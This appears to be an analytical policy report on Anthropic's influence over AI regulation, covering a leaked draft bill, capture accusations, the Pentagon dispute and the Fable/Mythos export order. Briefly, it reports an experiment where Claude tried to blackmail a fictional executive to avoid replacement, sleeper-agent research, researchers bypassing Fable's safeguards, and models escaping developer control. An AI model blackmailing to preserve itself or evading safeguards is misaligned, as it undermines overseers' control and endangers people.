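Some critics would object to Anthropic's role even if it had written a much stricter bill. Karpf argues that it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well, and he expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they get in the company's way. He cites an alternative from former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, who thinks the commission could enforce existing law much more aggressively. That would avoid relying on the labs for a new bill, though it would mostly deal with harms after they happened. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, similarly rejects Trump's view that no regulation is necessary but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

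Amodei replies that companies learn things from training and releasing models that outside drafters miss, such as when a rule would create bad incentives. He says he studied the economics of regulatory capture while working on SB 1047 and concluded that capture happens in some industries but that critics misapply the idea to AI. His point about experience is reasonable. The draft's security provisions, which even Hashim thought better than the FRONTIER Act's, may have benefited from that experience.

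That is a reason for legislators to consult companies, which is different from using their text. The House sponsors published a long discussion draft, took comments from outsiders, and introduced a revised bill seven weeks later. Anthropic showed its draft privately to a few offices, so Bullock and Calvin could criticize its lack of licensing and its instructions to the court only because somebody leaked it. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic had put its requests for SB 1047 in a public letter.

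However, keeping companies out of the drafting wouldn't remove their influence, because a company can shape a federal bill by shaping a state law first. Bullock noticed that the Great American AI Act copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53, which closely resembled what Anthropic had proposed to California in 2024. This influence was probably useful, since the sponsors could build on tested wording and add licensing and federal rulemaking that Anthropic hadn't proposed to California.

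### A weaker bill or a search for votes

Anthropic's best defense is that a strict bill is worthless if it can't pass. Cimino noted that some members of Congress are very reluctant to vote for an AI law that doesn't limit regulation in some other way. Preemption is an obvious concession to them, and the FRONTIER Act makes much the same one. The court procedure in Anthropic's draft might also have won votes. When Cruz blocked Mark Warner's bill in September, he said he would prefer a role for "independent judges", which is close to what the draft proposed.

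Amodei says Anthropic has used this approach since SB 1047. He says he concluded in 2024 that the original bill had no chance unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, so he worked on a compromise and tried to soften the industry's opposition. He still thinks safety advocates misjudged the politics and helped unite the opponents of regulation by pushing too strong a bill. But the compromise weakened SB 1047, and the bill still didn't become law.

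Seeking votes explains only part of the October draft. Nobody has identified a legislator who insisted that evaluators certify themselves, and the FRONTIER Act, which included licensing and a stronger emergency power, had already attracted sponsors from both parties. Amodei also defends the court procedure as better policy, so he evidently doesn't see it as just a concession to win Republican support. Hashim pointed out that the timing made the draft look worse, because security incidents over the summer had increased demand for strict rules since the FRONTIER Act was introduced. If Anthropic mainly wanted a law that could pass, it could have endorsed that bill and offered its own security provisions as amendments.

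In the draft, Anthropic asked for less than legislators were already offering and less than it had said in June that it wanted. There is much less evidence that the draft lowered what Congress was willing to do. No member is known to have adopted it or cited it as a reason to weaken another bill. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive within four days, and the company soon promised changes.

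According to Newsquawk, a financial news service, Punchbowl's sources said that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If that is right, Anthropic's influence was more direct, and strong enough to delay the Senate's most promising effort. But the report is brief, relies on anonymous sources and doesn't specify whether Anthropic thought the bill too weak, too strong or too broad in its preemption. Cruz and Klobuchar also had disagreements of their own.

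The leak probably limited the damage. Without it, a few congressional offices would have had a weak bill from the lab best known for caution, and the people most likely to object wouldn't have known it existed.

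## Industry and White House attacks on Anthropic

Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's leaked draft bill as too weak, but President Trump's adviser David Sacks complained that it would regulate too many companies. Since October 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of frightening people into regulation. Investors and a rival's president have funded campaigns against laws like the ones Anthropic supports, and Trump himself has attacked the company. These attacks are surprising if Anthropic makes self-governance look safe, because that would help people who oppose regulation.

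Most of the attacks are about what Anthropic asks governments to do, and few are about its voluntary safeguards. They may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem against premise 1, that a respected lab's commitments make frontier AI look responsibly managed.

### Sacks and Amodei in October 2025

The public quarrel began with an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media, Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's "AI and crypto czar", replied on X on October 14, 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the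 startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said California's SB 53 applied only to the largest AI companies, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He also listed ways Anthropic had worked with the administration, including a $200 million defense agreement and public praise for Trump's AI Action Plan.

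Amodei barely mentioned Anthropic's safety practices. He would presumably have said more about them if a reputation for caution had been winning over this administration. He evidently thought officials cared more about startups and beating China, and he was probably right.

The investor Reid Hoffman publicly defended Anthropic (Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). His support showed that the technology industry was divided, but he is a prominent Democratic donor, so it can't have helped Anthropic much with Republicans. In early December, Amodei went to Washington to repair relations, meeting administration officials and senators from both parties (Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*).

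### Campaign money

Two months before Sacks's post, opponents of state AI laws had launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million in initial funding. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network says it wants one national framework instead of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups to support state candidates who favor the AI industry.

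People don't usually spend this much to stop laws they already consider unlikely. Most of the leading labs had published safety policies by August 2025, so the backers' spending is decent evidence that these voluntary commitments had not removed the threat of legislation. The threat might still have been greater without them.

Anthropic became a direct opponent in February 2026, when it gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The donation gave its rivals an electoral reason to attack it, whatever they thought of its safety record.

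### The Defense Department dispute

The defense agreement that Amodei had cited as proof of cooperation led to Anthropic's worst conflict with the government. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "radical left, woke company". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to harm the United States. Anthropic sued in March. That spring, courts disagreed about whether to suspend the designation while the case continued.

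This dispute was about whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its product. An official who sided with either Hegseth or Anthropic could favor or oppose strict rules for frontier labs. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how opponents of regulation see Anthropic's safety commitments.

Anthropic enforced its own rule even though doing so hurt the company considerably, which is evidence of its sincerity. The administration would not accept a company's private rule when it restricted the government, but seven months later it praised the industry's "self-policing".

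The word "woke" also relates to a separate dispute about political bias. Some conservatives had already accused Anthropic's models of such bias in 2025. Amodei responded in his October statement by citing a study from the conservative Manhattan Institute, which found Anthropic's main model at the time less biased than most of its competitors. People who dislike the company for its supposed politics may have no view about its safety policy.

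### From "hoax" to "fixed costs"

The argument about regulation resumed in August, when Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses and are notorious for long lines. Kahn replied in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* (2026) that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to regulatory capture and that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

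After Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down by themselves. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "to agree not to build it". According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he also told them to stop seeking an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, under which people can sue the maker of a product that harms them.

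Sacks's advice is hard to act on. He recommended that competitors agree to limit what they build, but such an agreement may violate antitrust law, and he opposed the exemption that could make it legally safe. He also treated liability and approval as alternatives, although the European Union is combining liability with regulation. From December 9, it will hold makers of standalone software strictly liable for defects, in addition to the testing duties in its AI Act.

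On September 14, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Sacks agreed two days later. He also suggested that researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had helped set off the new calls for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). His accusation that Anthropic manufactures alarm differs from that of the critics who worry about legitimization, who say the company causes complacency.

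By late October, lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with AI executives in general. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described the executives as becoming "a monumental political liability".

When Amodei published his five principles for legislation on November 30, Sacks again called the plan "regulatory capture". He objected that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models businesses are building (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

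### The capture charge at its strongest

Sacks's argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having bad motives, because fixed compliance costs favor large companies regardless of who proposed the rules. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is about 0.04% of revenue for a company with $47 billion in revenue, which was Anthropic's annualized figure in May. It is 4% for a company with $500 million in revenue and 40% for one with $50 million.

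A threshold based on computing power could also catch more companies over time. As computation gets cheaper, ordinary businesses may be able to train models that only leading labs can afford now. Sacks made this point about Anthropic's draft bill in October. He thought some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

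Flexible rules carry a related danger. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) warns that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable companies it deals with. She also compares audits and evaluations before release to a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches just as it becomes able to compete at the frontier.

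#### Who would have to comply

SB 53's main duties don't apply to developers earning less than $500 million a year, which addresses much of the complaint about small companies. Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. That would make little sense if the company were trying to crush startups.

Anthropic's June framework lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations but keeps a size test based on AI revenue or research spending. No matter how cheap computation became, a company with $50 million in revenue that builds custom models for hospitals would be exempt unless its research budget was enormous. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a bill that used only the computing threshold.

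The size test protects medium-sized challengers less. A developer earning $600 million would face roughly the same fixed costs as Anthropic with about one-eightieth of the revenue. A well-funded startup with no product could also be covered if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Few companies are in this position, but they include some of Anthropic's most likely future competitors.

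#### Where the frontier is

Sacks says the proposed 10^25 threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations used for leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Figures Anthropic disclosed on December 4 weaken this argument. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Many of Anthropic's own models therefore used less than ten times the threshold amount.

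A reader replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out the strongest models, such as Mythos, having used more. Sacks could therefore still be right about the largest models, but a threshold near 10^27 would miss many capable ones.

McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. He can't check this, since labs keep their computing figures secret. If he is right, the proposal is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than most of its policy positions, because it would burden the company more than its rivals.

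But the disclosure is awkward for Anthropic's support of SB 53. California's threshold is 10^26, so the law Anthropic endorsed to hold frontier labs accountable apparently doesn't treat most of the company's 2026 models as frontier models. McCandlish said relying on this threshold alone had also left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic did call 10^26 a starting point when it endorsed the bill.

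#### Open models

Rules can also favor labs that keep their model weights private, even if the rules never mention open models. Anthropic can withdraw Claude because customers use it through the company's own systems. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so regulators who might need to stop such a model would have to act before release.

Anthropic would gain commercially if fewer free alternatives were available. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed about open models and China all year. Huang also has a commercial interest, because Nvidia sells chips for training and running open models.

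There is also a safety reason for caution. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customize until few safeguards remain. A law could both address that danger and help Anthropic. This part of the capture charge is the hardest to answer with an exemption for open models, because the law would then not cover some of the models that worry safety advocates most.

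### Other labs that want federal rules

Sacks has singled out Anthropic, but Anthropic is no longer the only lab asking for a law. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint that would write the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and override the states. It would also require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the agency missed a deadline. Khan contrasts this with Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, which would let the government block or reverse a release.

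She also warns that if Congress displaced state laws under OpenAI's plan before CAISI had working methods for measuring the risks, there could be a period with no effective state or federal rules. A company's sincere request for federal regulation can therefore leave the public less protected for several years.

OpenAI's position moved closer to Anthropic's on November 30. Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, and for labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. The same day, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said that week there was "no path forward without regulation".

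Brockman had helped pay for the campaign against state AI laws, so a person can oppose one kind of rule and later ask for another. Anthropic's wish for regulation can't fully explain the attacks on it, since OpenAI now wants some form of regulation too and Sacks hasn't treated OpenAI as the main culprit. But the charge of regulatory capture is somewhat stronger when all the largest companies want limits, because rules that suit every incumbent may be bad for everyone else.

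### Whether the attacks refute the argument

Sacks exaggerates Anthropic's influence when he says it caused a "regulatory frenzy". The company endorsed SB 53 late, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act without its support. If he were right, Anthropic would be strengthening the push for law, which critics say it weakens. His anger is better evidence of Anthropic's aims than of its effect on legislation.

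People can also resent Anthropic and still cite labs' voluntary action as an argument against law. Sacks came close to making this argument in September when he told labs to restrain themselves and stop asking for an approval process. Basu reported that Trump later presented the White House accord as proof that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself. Seven months earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, one of the accord's signatories.

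This makes premise 1 less important than it seemed. An official who distrusts Anthropic can still point to an agreement that includes it. But voluntary commitments don't seem to be the reason either man opposed regulation, and both had other reasons available.

Some opponents of regulation make a case that doesn't depend on trusting the labs' promises. *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), a conservative commentary in The Patriot Post, quotes Amodei's admission that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside AI models, and uses it against Anthropic to argue for self-governance. It argues that the government almost certainly understands no more, and asks why officials would judge safety better than the people building the models.

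### Reassuring some officials and alarming others

Anthropic might instead reassure officials who already like it and alarm those who don't, and the two effects would add up. A friendly Democrat might accept a weak bill because Anthropic supports it, while a hostile Republican might reject the bill for the same reason.

The alarm is easy to document, but it is mostly about Anthropic's influence. An official who fears that one company is writing the rules may not become more worried about AI, so this kind of alarm creates little demand for a law.

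There is less evidence that Anthropic's conduct reassures people that the industry can govern itself. Scott Wiener praised Anthropic as a leader on safety when he accepted amendments that weakened SB 1047, which fits this idea. But the Democrats who supported Mark Warner's bill in September knew about the labs' voluntary measures and still wanted compulsory rules, and safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft bill in October despite the company's reputation.

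### Safety as a partisan cause

The attacks could also slow legislation by making Republicans feel they have to oppose AI safety. This could happen even if Anthropic reassured no one. A Republican senator worried about AI could still avoid a bill that colleagues associate with a "woke" company and with fears the president calls a hoax.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk rose to the top during 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. He thought a backlash was inevitable. He blames other people for it, but Anthropic's own warnings and its fights with the administration may have contributed since then.

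So far, there is little evidence from votes that AI safety divides the parties. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, before most of these attacks. The Illinois House provided stronger evidence in May 2026, when it unanimously passed an audit bill that Anthropic had endorsed, three months after Trump called Anthropic a radical left company. The FRONTIER Act attracted sponsors from both parties that July. Disagreements did reemerge in the Senate's bipartisan talks in September, but they had done so by September 11, three days before the "hoax" remark.

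The House's 2025 vote for the moratorium is limited evidence that members supported it. The provision was part of a huge budget bill that passed without any Democratic votes, so members were mainly voting on taxes and spending.

Polls from 2025 also found broad agreement. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. A Gallup survey that spring found that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Both surveys came before Sacks's first attack, so they are a baseline but can't show whether opinion has divided since. Elected Republicans may also respond more to Trump than to these voters.

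A partisan split would matter more from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. They could bring AI bills to a vote more easily, but most bills will still need some Republican support in the Senate and Trump's signature. Anthropic may therefore not be the best advocate for a law it wants. Republicans such as Josh Hawley can argue for mandatory testing on national security grounds without defending the company.

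## Presenting catastrophic AI risk as a national security matter

Republicans who would never support "AI safety" may still worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons and China. Anthropic has described AI risk to Congress in these terms since 2023, and more often since Trump returned to office. This has helped get officials' attention, but it may not lead to laws, because a president can often act on a security threat without Congress.

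### From compulsory tests to chips and back

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its RSP, Amodei asked a Senate subcommittee to focus on dangers two or three years away (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, 2023). His main example was that AI could soon help many more people carry out a large biological attack. He thought threats to humanity as a whole were real but too abstract for policymakers to tackle directly, and suggested working on nearer dangers as practice.

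Amodei made the security argument before Anthropic made its best-known promises, and at that time he paired it with a demand for strict rules. He wanted laws requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, and he said a "substantial slowdown" in AI development might be necessary. He also argued that if the United States kept advanced chips away from China and other adversaries, it would have enough of a lead to impose rigorous standards on its own companies.

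The demand was weaker in 2025. That February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). In its statement on the summit, Anthropic put the need for democracies to lead in AI ahead of security risks, and asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. In March, Anthropic (2025) told the White House that it strongly supported efforts to strengthen "America's dominance and leadership" in AI. A forum summary, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, lists six areas of recommendations, including government testing, chip controls and electricity for data centers, but not a duty to pass a test before release.

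In June, Jack Clark told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that winning the AI race was "necessary but not sufficient", because safety mattered too (*Testimony of Jack Clark*; Clark, 2025). He described an experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, and argued that America could manage such risks at home but not in China. He asked for tighter chip controls, more government capacity to test models, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies.

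Two remarks in Clark's written testimony come close to the reassurance that critics worry about. He contrasted the Chinese company DeepSeek with "all U.S. frontier AI Labs", which he said had policies for testing their models and adding safeguards. He also wrote that some risks are hard to test for, "which underscores a need for trust in AI model developers". A legislator could take the first remark to mean that the whole American industry was careful, which is premise 2 of the critics' argument. The conclusion in the second remark is odd, since risks that outsiders can't detect are also a reason to give outsiders more power to look.

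In December 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told senators that the one point to remember was the importance of chips and chipmaking tools (Chhabra (2025), in *Statement for the Record*). The hearing was about competition with China, so this emphasis is unsurprising. Anthropic also supported SB 53 and a federal transparency standard that year. But an official who heard only its security case would have heard much less about binding rules for American labs than senators heard in 2023.

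The strict demand returned in June 2026, in the essay that called for binding regulation. Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed mandatory testing based on the Federal Aviation Administration's. He also wanted tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries.

| Date | Audience | Leading security concern | Main rule proposed for American labs |
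|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Senate subcommittee | Biological attacks | Models must pass tests before release |
| February 2025 | Governments, after the Paris summit | Authoritarian states taking the lead | Enforced transparency about safety plans |
| June 2025 | House committee on the Chinese Communist Party | China, misuse and accidents | Export restrictions on some model weights |
| June 2026 | Policymakers and the public | Cyberattacks, with biological risks possibly next | Compulsory testing, with a power to block models |

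### Why the argument works on officials

Officials who have mocked warnings about superintelligence can protect a water plant from hackers without admitting they were wrong. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name, but the renamed CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). Goldman notes that officials justified the new interest in testing mostly by citing immediate national security threats, and less by citing AI ethics or existential danger.

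Existing agencies and laws also cover security threats. The Treasury already monitors risks to banks, and the Commerce Department licenses sensitive exports. These departments can act without waiting for Congress to create a new regulator.

Finally, hacking ability is relatively easy to demonstrate. A tester can give a model some software, see which flaws it finds and check whether its attack works. Showing that a model would resist human control is much harder, because a model that behaves well in a test might behave differently elsewhere. Clark cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents" as evidence of this difficulty.

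### What Mythos changed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected companies and agencies so they could fix their software first. Anthropic reported that over a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company worried most about what the model could do with such flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that it could turn them into working attack tools and combine those into a complete attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* points out that building such tools had always slowed attackers down.

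Anthropic's caution alarmed people. The company was in a close race but refused to sell its best product to most customers, which made its warning much easier to believe than an essay would have been. Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in financial leaders to discuss the danger to banks. On April 17, administration officials met Amodei, and the White House became far more conciliatory toward the company (GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation*).

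Vance's position changed the most. On a call that month, he told the heads of the largest AI companies that the new models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments couldn't defend, according to the Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. The White House was soon considering formal oversight of advanced models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on May 6 that future models might have to be "proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

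Other officials quickly retreated from that comparison, including White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI czar (Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026)). Sacks said people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", and that it wouldn't be one if they used AI to strengthen their defenses. The Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials friendly to industry then fought over who should test models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

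It is hard to say how much of the shift Mythos caused. Sacks had left in late March, before the announcement, and Tech Brew's *Trump's AI reversal* describes Wiles and Bessent, who took over much of his role, as more concerned with security. The White House was already changing, and Mythos probably gave it a concrete reason to act.

The administration took modest action. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* contrasts the voluntary order Trump signed in June with the dramatic change that Mythos had seemed likely to bring. By September, Vance himself was praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation. He had evidently accepted that the models were dangerous without concluding that the companies needed binding rules.

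### The order against Fable and Mythos

Ten days after signing the voluntary order, the administration used compulsion. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, for trusted partners only, had fewer. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

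Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

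On the evening of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, wherever they lived. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

#### The legal power

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export. He cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep sensitive goods from foreign military intelligence services. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" and that, according to an export control expert, the department had never before used that power under the 2018 law.

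The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains why the order was legally doubtful. Anthropic's customers send questions to a model on the company's computers and never receive a copy of it. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked the power. The military intelligence regulation also concerns specific countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

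#### The evidence and the outcome

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a minor problem. It later tested other models on the same tasks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same attack code. If so, the Amazon report was a poor reason to withdraw Fable while leaving those models on sale.

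The administration gave a different account but published little evidence for it. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation rather than a phone call. Officials had some reason for caution because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. A broader bypass might have exposed much more dangerous abilities, though outsiders still can't judge how likely that was.

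The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and lifted all restrictions on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work toward a "shared, voluntary" industry standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes these security commitments as what the government got in exchange.

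Outsiders had no rule to consult during these 18 days. Lutnick's order bound Anthropic, but it gave other labs no standard to follow, and it ended with new voluntary commitments. That same month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at the government's request, without any published order.

### What the security argument costs

The government can keep much more information secret when it treats a problem as a matter of national security. It never published the order to Anthropic, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) warned that private orders to single companies leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Other developers couldn't learn from Fable what they needed to fix.

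Personal contacts also matter more when there is no public procedure. Bessent doesn't oversee AI testing, yet Amazon took its concerns to him, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A small company that found the same problem might not have known whom to call. Amazon sells Claude through its cloud service and also builds competing models, so its motives were at least mixed, even if its researchers were right.

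Officials could abuse such informal power. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* raises the possibility of officials holding back models they consider "woke" or pressing companies for unrelated favors. That worry was especially reasonable in June, because Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court. There is no proof that the administration was retaliating, but a published standard would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

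#### Dangers that don't come from foreigners

Export controls restrict access by nationality, which is an odd response to a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a French hospital's security team lost access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that such restrictions shut out allies and foreign safety institutes, which weakens the evidence available to everyone. Restrictions on foreign users would also do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control inside the United States, as several did that summer.

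This framing can leave out ordinary harms too. In 2023, Amodei suggested that compulsory tests might also cover bias, privacy and misinformation. None of these is among the four risks in Anthropic's June 2026 framework. Amodei's essay that month still discusses other problems, with long sections on jobs and surveillance, but the framework would not require models to be tested for them.

The security argument can leave room for discussing loss of control. At Clark's hearing on China, Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the blackmail experiment and about models that might behave normally for months before turning harmful. Clark had got a hearing by talking about China, and he used part of it to talk about loss of control. *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes a description of the hearing as the most serious discussion of advanced AI Congress had ever held.

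#### The race as an argument against rules

If losing the lead to China would be disastrous, any rule that slows American labs looks dangerous. Technology executives used this argument against oversight in May, according to Tech Brew, even though China already requires regulators to approve models before launch. Ted Cruz made a similar point when he blocked Mark Warner's bill. Since 2023, Amodei has answered that chip controls protect the lead, so America can adopt some rules without losing it.

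That answer works better for some rules than for others. A 45-day review before release would take away little of a lab's lead if the lab could keep developing its next model during the review. The speed limit Amodei proposed in November would take away much more. If a lab made three big advances a year and lost the full 60 to 90 days each time, it would fall behind by 180 to 270 days. Amodei thinks the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a year of such delays could use up most of it. Unless China also slowed down, a senator persuaded by Anthropic to fear losing the race could cite the company's own figures against its strictest proposal.

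### Binding rules or managed self-governance

Within the administration, the security argument has mostly produced a managed form of self-governance, in which companies still write their own safeguards and decide when to release models, but officials have more access and can threaten the companies. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a congressman asked what would make the next lab cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they didn't follow the voluntary process. He also said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

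This is stricter than self-governance without a threat, and the economists' models suggest that a credible threat can improve voluntary safeguards. But companies respond best to a threat when they know how to avoid it. A lab that tested its model with the government and got approval could still lose it three days after release, so the safest course might be to stay friendly with the White House. A new president can also cancel such an order. Biden used emergency production powers in 2023 to make labs share test results, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

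In Congress, the June dispute seems to have strengthened the case for legislation. Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick what evidence and criteria he had used and whether he would apply them to other companies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Five weeks later, one of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency power includes the kind of procedural protections Anthropic lacked in June. The timing doesn't prove that the dispute inspired those protections, but the dispute gave legislators an unusually clear example of why such a power needs rules.

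Anthropic also kept asking for a law when it had good reason to want less government. On the night it shut down Fable, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set by law. When it got the model back, it said the new arrangements should become "strong regulation" that applied equally to every frontier developer. The administration had already got much of what it wanted from the company without a law.
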